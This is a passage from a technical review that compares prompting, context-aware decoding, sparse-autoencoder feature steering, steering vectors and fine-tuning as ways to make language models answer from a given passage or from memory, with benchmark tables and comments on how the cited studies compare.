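The method that takes the least effort is a written instruction, such as "answer only from the passage". A prompt can also include examples of the wanted behaviour. Zhao and colleagues tested prompts with three such examples, each with a passage that contradicts the model's memory. Every example gives the passage's answer to steer the model toward context, or the answer from the model's memory to steer it toward memory.

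Deleting the passage from the prompt also makes the model answer from memory. Lou and colleagues kept only test questions that the model answers correctly without the passage, so deleting it would score close to 100 percent, while their steering vector reached at most 80.9 percent on NQ-Swap. Steering toward memory is therefore useful mainly when the passage has to stay in the prompt. For example, the user may be discussing the passage but want one answer from the model's memory, or it may be unclear which part of a long prompt is false.

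### Context-aware decoding

Context-aware decoding, or CAD, is a form of contrastive decoding that leaves the activations alone and changes how the model picks each token. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run the model twice for every token, once with the passage $c$ and once without it. They then compare the logits, which are the scores that the model converts into probabilities. With $x$ for the question and $y_{<t}$ for the answer so far, the next token $y_t$ comes from

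$$\mathrm{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,\mathrm{logit}(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t}) - \alpha\,\mathrm{logit}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how strongly CAD favours tokens that the passage made more likely. At 0, the model decodes as usual.

Suppose a passage gives London as the capital of France. With the passage, the model's scores are 3 for "London" and 3.5 for "Paris", so it answers "Paris". Without the passage, they are 0 and 5. At $\alpha = 1$, CAD gives "London" a score of $2 \times 3 - 0 = 6$ and "Paris" a score of $2 \times 3.5 - 5 = 2$, so the answer changes to "London". If the scores were the same with and without the passage, CAD would leave them unchanged.

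The formula can also shift the model toward answers from memory if $\alpha$ is negative. At $\alpha = -1$ the first term disappears, and the model answers as if it had never seen the passage. Values between −1 and 0 mix the predictions made with and without the passage.

CAD can also promote an implausible word. If a third word scored −1 with the passage and −9 without it, its new score would be $2 \times (-1) + 9 = 7$. The word would beat "London", although the model gave it a probability below 1 percent even with the passage.

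On NQ-Swap, CAD raised the share of contextual answers from 9.6 to 37.7 percent in the original 30-billion-parameter LLaMA. In OPT models, the gain grew with model size. It was much smaller in FLAN-T5, which had learned to follow instructions and already used the passage well. The 11-billion-parameter version rose only from 73.0 to 77.1 percent. It also lost 3 points on the original questions, where the passage is accurate. Shi and colleagues attribute that loss to FLAN-T5's training on those questions. Most current models have instruction training too, so the large gains in older models may not predict how much CAD would help now.

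CAD applies the same $\alpha$ at every token, whether or not the passage is relevant there. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) identifies this as a weakness. It describes a later method that measures how far apart the two predictions are at each token and uses that distance to guide decoding.

### SpARE against examples and CAD

Zhao and colleagues compared both methods with SpARE. The figures are exact match with the wanted answer, in percent:

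| Model, test set and direction | Unsteered | CAD | In-context examples | SpARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, NQ-Swap, toward memory | 26.6 | 33.7 | 43.7 | 47.5 |
| Llama2-7B, NQ-Swap, toward memory | 22.2 | 31.2 | 31.7 | 43.8 |
| Gemma2-9B, NQ-Swap, toward memory | 26.3 | 41.2 | 43.1 | 44.1 |
| Llama3-8B, MacNoise, toward memory | 19.0 | 28.6 | 29.5 | 30.7 |
| Llama2-7B, MacNoise, toward memory | 22.4 | 30.8 | 31.2 | 35.4 |
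| Gemma2-9B, MacNoise, toward memory | 17.1 | 33.2 | 21.9 | 35.5 |
| Llama3-8B, NQ-Swap, toward context | 42.7 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 77.7 |
| Llama2-7B, NQ-Swap, toward context | 41.7 | 54.7 | 63.3 | 69.3 |
| Gemma2-9B, NQ-Swap, toward context | 46.0 | 63.1 | 70.2 | 73.8 |
| Llama3-8B, MacNoise, toward context | 69.4 | 78.7 | 51.8 | 92.2 |
| Llama2-7B, MacNoise, toward context | 62.4 | 70.1 | 47.5 | 87.3 |
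| Gemma2-9B, MacNoise, toward context | 59.3 | 64.1 | 47.2 | 88.0 |

SpARE has the highest score in every row, but on NQ-Swap, prompting with three good examples comes close. For switching Gemma to answers from memory, SpARE leads by only 1 point, while the prompting score has a standard deviation of 3.6 points.

On MacNoise, examples meant to steer toward context made all three models follow the context less, by 12 to 18 points. Zhao and colleagues don't explain this. MacNoise passages sometimes still contain traces of the true answer, so an example may contain a passage that seems to support two answers.

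The researchers' conclusion that contrastive decoding struggles to steer toward memory holds for DoLa but fits CAD less well. DoLa, which compares predictions from different layers of the model, fell below the unsteered model in five of the six rows toward memory. CAD trailed SpARE by 11 to 24 points toward context, but by only 2 to 5 points toward memory in four of the six rows. When steering toward memory, however, CAD spoiled many answers that already came from memory. When steering toward context, it kept existing contextual answers better than any other method.

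The comparison leaves out a plain written instruction, which is what most users would try first.

### Testing only prompts that the model resists

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger gap. In their tests of steering toward context, Key Path Identification reached 50.7 to 79.3 percent, compared with 7.5 to 22.8 percent for in-context examples and 8.2 to 17.0 percent for CAD. The researchers tried five sets of in-context examples and reported the best result.

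The two papers' results differ mostly because they used different test prompts. Zhang and colleagues kept only prompts on which the model had ignored the passage. On NQ-Swap with Llama-3-8B, SpARE scores 46 points higher than in-context examples in Zhang and colleagues' test and 4 points higher in Zhao and colleagues' test.

To see how the selection produces this, suppose a model follows the passage on 600 of 1,000 prompts and ignores it on the other 400.

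| Invented results | Examples | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Answers switched, out of 400 | 80 | 280 |
| Existing contextual answers kept, out of 600 | 580 | 540 |
| Score on the 400 resistant prompts | 20% | 70% |
| Score on all 1,000 prompts | 66% | 82% |

The gap is 50 points on the resistant prompts and 16 points on all prompts. The comparison on resistant prompts also leaves out an advantage of examples, which is that they preserve more of the existing answers.

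The selection probably disadvantages CAD most, because CAD amplifies the passage's effect on the model's output, and on many of the selected prompts that effect was small. Zhang and colleagues also set $\alpha$ to 0.5 after trying values up to 1.5, while Shi and colleagues used 1 for conflicts.

The test is still useful in practice because it shows that when a model has already ignored a passage, adding examples to the prompt or using context-aware decoding (CAD) will rarely change its answer, while feature steering often will.

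### Eight rival methods on one test

Lou and colleagues ran the widest comparison, with eight other methods. Besides SpARE, ContextFocus and the learned coordinate of Minder and colleagues, it includes:

- CK-PLUG, which adjusts the probabilities of tokens during decoding
- CSKS, which uses small proxy models to shift the larger model's output
- PH3 and JuICE, which intervene on attention heads
- IRCAN, which reweights neurons that respond to the context.

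The paper's table credits CK-PLUG to the SpARE paper, but the method comes from *Parameters vs. Context* (Bi and colleagues, 2025). The table also swaps the sources of PH3, which comes from Jin and colleagues (2024), and JuICE, which comes from Li, Chen and Tong (2025).

Averaging the four models' scores on NQ-Swap gives these rates of wanted answers, in percent:

| Method | Toward memory | Toward context |
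|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 39 | 46 |
| ContextFocus | 47 | 52 |
| PH3 | 52 | 52 |
| Learned coordinate | 54 | 53 |
| CSKS | 56 | 57 |
| CK-PLUG | 60 | 58 |
| SpARE | 60 | 58 |
| JuICE | 61 | 57 |
| Lou and colleagues' vector | 63 | 59 |

The vector ranks first in both columns, but only by about 2 points. The test split had at most about 600 questions per model, and a score near 55 percent on 600 questions has a standard error of 2 points. The paper gives no ranges for the other methods in this comparison. The results show that several quite different methods work about equally well, but are weak evidence for their exact order.

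The paper puts some of the vector's scores in bold even though other methods scored higher, which makes the vector look slightly stronger than it is. For shifting Llama toward context, the vector's 55.5 percent is in bold, although CSKS scored 57.2 and ContextFocus 56.8. On LongMemEval, a test of memory for earlier chats, the vector's 45.4 for Llama and 43.8 for Qwen are in bold, although CK-PLUG scored 46.8 and 44.1.

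CK-PLUG is the most informative comparison because it changes only the decoding. On the seven tasks with documents, conversations and rules, both CK-PLUG and the vector improved on the unsteered model in all 28 combinations of task and model, and the vector's gains were larger in 25 of them. On RGB, for example, Llama scored 62 unsteered, 71 with CK-PLUG and 82 with the vector. Improving results across many tasks therefore doesn't require editing activations.

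Success on conflicts doesn't guarantee such an improvement. JuICE was one of the best methods on NQ-Swap but lowered the score in 23 of the 28 combinations.

### Why scores don't carry across papers

Before any steering, three papers report very different rates of contextual answers on MacNoise for closely related models:

| Study | Model | Unsteered contextual answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama3-8B | 69.4 |
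| Lou and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 27.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 2.3 |

The last figure is low because of the prompts Zhang and colleagues chose. Even with Key Path Identification, their Llama-3-8B scores below Zhao and colleagues' unsteered model.

The gap between 69 and 27 percent has several likely causes. Lou and colleagues give no credit when a model repeats the passage's claim and then corrects it, while the worked examples in Zhao and colleagues' prompts make such corrections less likely. In those examples, the passage also always contains the answer, which may encourage copying.

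Each method's gain over its own unsteered model is somewhat easier to compare, but it also depends on how many of that model's answers were left to change.

### Fine-tuning a model to follow its context

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of the wanted behaviour. A developer can update all the weights or use a lighter method such as LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices to add to them.

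*SI-FACT* (Fu, 2025) fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct to be faithful to its context using contrastive learning, which moves the model's representations of faithful answers closer together and pushes unfaithful ones away. The method also reduces the need for human-labeled training data. On two knowledge-conflict benchmarks, ECARE_KRE and COSE_KRE, it improved the rate of contextual answers by 6.2 percent over the best competing method. The steering studies above don't use those benchmarks, so we can't use this result to compare fine-tuning with steering vectors.

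The comparisons described earlier are also inconclusive. Setting Minder and colleagues' coordinate scored 83 percent, fairly close to the 95 percent for a written instruction, but the model had already been fine-tuned. SHIFT's gates beat conventional fine-tuning on some questions, but training them also takes thousands of examples.

Fine-tuning for faithfulness can leave a model with a fixed preference for the prompt, which is a problem when the prompt is wrong. Minder and colleagues avoided this by training on both instructions to answer from the prompt and instructions to answer from memory, so that the user could still choose. Fine-tuning can also accidentally weaken a model's safety training, which *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) gives as one reason to look for alternatives.

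### AxBench

Outside knowledge conflicts, the main comparison of steering with prompting and fine-tuning is AxBench. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, asked two Gemma-2 models to work each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to unrelated requests. A language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on the concept, $s_c$, on how well it met the request, $s_r$, and on fluency, $s_f$. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

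$$S = \frac{3}{1/s_c + 1/s_r + 1/s_f}$$

An answer with grades of 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5, but any grade of 0 makes the score 0. Steering with a vector that forces the concept into every sentence therefore scores 0 if the model stops answering the request.

Prompting had the highest average steering score, 0.894, over four combinations of model and layer. LoRA averaged 0.615, a difference in means 0.239, and SAE features 0.165. The models met the requests less well as the strength of any steering method increased. Choosing SAE features by how well they detected a concept greatly improved detection but slightly lowered the steering score.

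Prompting may have a smaller advantage in controlling whether a model answers from its prompt or from memory than it has on AxBench. AxBench requests, such as mentioning a bridge, are easy to put into words, and instruction-tuned models have been trained on many like them. Models are less reliable when told which source to use. The ordinary Llama followed both versions of that instruction in only 45 percent of pairs.

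### Replies to AxBench

Some researchers have replied that AxBench used poorly chosen SAE features. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) closed most of the gap by selecting features for their influence on the output. They found that the inputs that activate a feature are poor predictors of how well it steers.

Jørgensen and Hansen also got much better results from SAEs. However, performance fell only modestly when they selected features by which texts activated them, without testing the features' influence on the output, so better labels may matter as much as a causal test. They still describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model and consider it less useful in production than in research.

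Other researchers have responded by training the steering vector instead of computing it from averages. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RePS, which trains one intervention both to promote a concept and to suppress it. RePS substantially narrowed the gap with prompting in Gemma models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. When the task was to suppress a concept, it also kept working under adversarial prompts that made a written instruction fail. This could help when a retrieved page contains planted commands, though the experiments didn't involve choosing between sources.

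### Steering that imitates a prompt

Heyman and Vandeputte began by measuring how a successful steering prompt changes a model's activations. They ran the same response through the model with and without the steering instruction and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector makes the same change at every token it edits.

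Their method, Prompt Steering Replacement, lets the size of the edit depend on the token's own activation $h$:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\max(0,\; w \cdot h + b)\,v$$

Training sets the vector $v$, the weights $w$ and the offset $b$. If $w \cdot h + b$ is 1.5 for one token and −0.7 for the next, the first token receives $1.5\alpha v$ and the second receives nothing. The best version edits every layer and learns to reproduce the activations the prompt would cause. The researchers train it only on responses where the prompt worked, so it can outperform the prompt.

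These are AxBench scores for edits in layer 20, or in all layers for the last method:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Difference in means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Single vector trained with RePS | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.714 | not tested |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Prompt Steering Replacement | 0.871 | 1.120 |

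The original finding that prompting beats every form of steering no longer holds. Steering's gain comes from including the concept more often, and the smaller model's answers became noticeably less relevant to the request.

Prompt Steering Replacement did not consistently beat prompting on IFEval, which tests whether models follow rules about format and language. Some instructions seem to need more than one direction per layer. Combining steering with prompting worked better than either alone. Using a single-layer activation edit alongside the written instruction raised accuracy by 7 to 24 points across four models, but lowered coherence by up to 6 points.

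Heyman and Vandeputte didn't test their method on knowledge conflicts, but it would suit such conflicts. Minder and colleagues' paired instructions could supply the training data, even with a model that follows those instructions only some of the time.

### Access and cost

Prompting is often the only option for a model behind a commercial interface. Context-aware decoding (CAD) requires the model's scores for possible next tokens, with and without the passage. Steering requires access to the model's activations. Fine-tuning requires access to the weights, or a provider that offers it as a service.

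Applying a steering vector takes very little computation. Adding it at one token in one layer of an 8-billion-parameter model takes a few thousand additions, while processing that token takes billions of operations. Context-aware decoding (CAD) runs the model twice for every token it writes, although the second run has a shorter prompt because it leaves out the passage. In-context examples also add computation because they lengthen every prompt.

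SAE methods differ in what they need at run time. Key Path Identification adds fixed multiples of a few vectors, so it doesn't need the SAE once the features have been chosen. SpARE has to measure each selected feature on every prompt. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the SAEs for Llama-3-8B keep only the strongest features on each input, so SpARE needs the whole encoder to find out which ones are active. Each encoder has about 537 million entries (4,096 × 131,072), so the four layers that SpARE edits need 2.1 billion, about a quarter of the model's own parameter count.

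Tuning adds to the set-up work. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) note that each SAE feature needs its own steering strength, which researchers currently find by trying many values. The team used the closeness of a feature's vector to its neighbours to partly predict, before running the model, which features would be hard to steer. The correlation was moderate, at most 0.55 in absolute value, so the prediction can shorten the search but not replace it.

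| Method | Access needed | Set-up cost | Running cost | Reversibility | Two-way control | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | Prompt | Almost none | A few tokens | Immediate | Yes | The model may ignore it, and planted text may override it |
| In-context examples | Prompt | A few examples | Longer prompts | Immediate | Yes | Results depend on the examples and can get worse |
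| CAD | Next-token scores | Tuning one number | Two runs per token | Immediate | Yes, but weaker at keeping answers from memory | Little effect when the passage barely changes the scores |
| Dense vector or coordinate | Activations | Hundreds or thousands of prompts, plus tuning | Almost none | Immediate | Yes | Breaks some answers when there is no conflict |
| SAE features | Activations and SAEs | Low with existing SAEs, very high without | Almost none to moderate | Immediate | SpARE yes, Key Path Identification only toward context | Can fail on passages of a new kind |
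| Fine-tuning | Weights or a training service | Training data and computing time | None extra | Restore the old weights or remove the LoRA matrices | Only if training covers both sources | Can fix one preference or weaken safety training |

A written instruction is the natural first choice for a hosted model or for occasional questions. If the model ignores the instruction, in-context examples are worth adding once tests show that they help on the passages in question. Context-aware decoding (CAD) suits an open model that must stay close to its documents when there is no data for building a steering vector and the extra computation is acceptable.

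A dense vector is a better fit for an open model that handles many requests and must answer some from the prompt and others from memory. The operator can reverse the vector's sign or turn it off without editing the prompt, and can combine it with an instruction. SAE features make sense when suitable SAEs already exist, especially for researchers who want to examine which features change the answer. Fine-tuning is most attractive when there are enough examples for training and testing, and the same rule will apply for a long time, such as always answering from a company's current documents.
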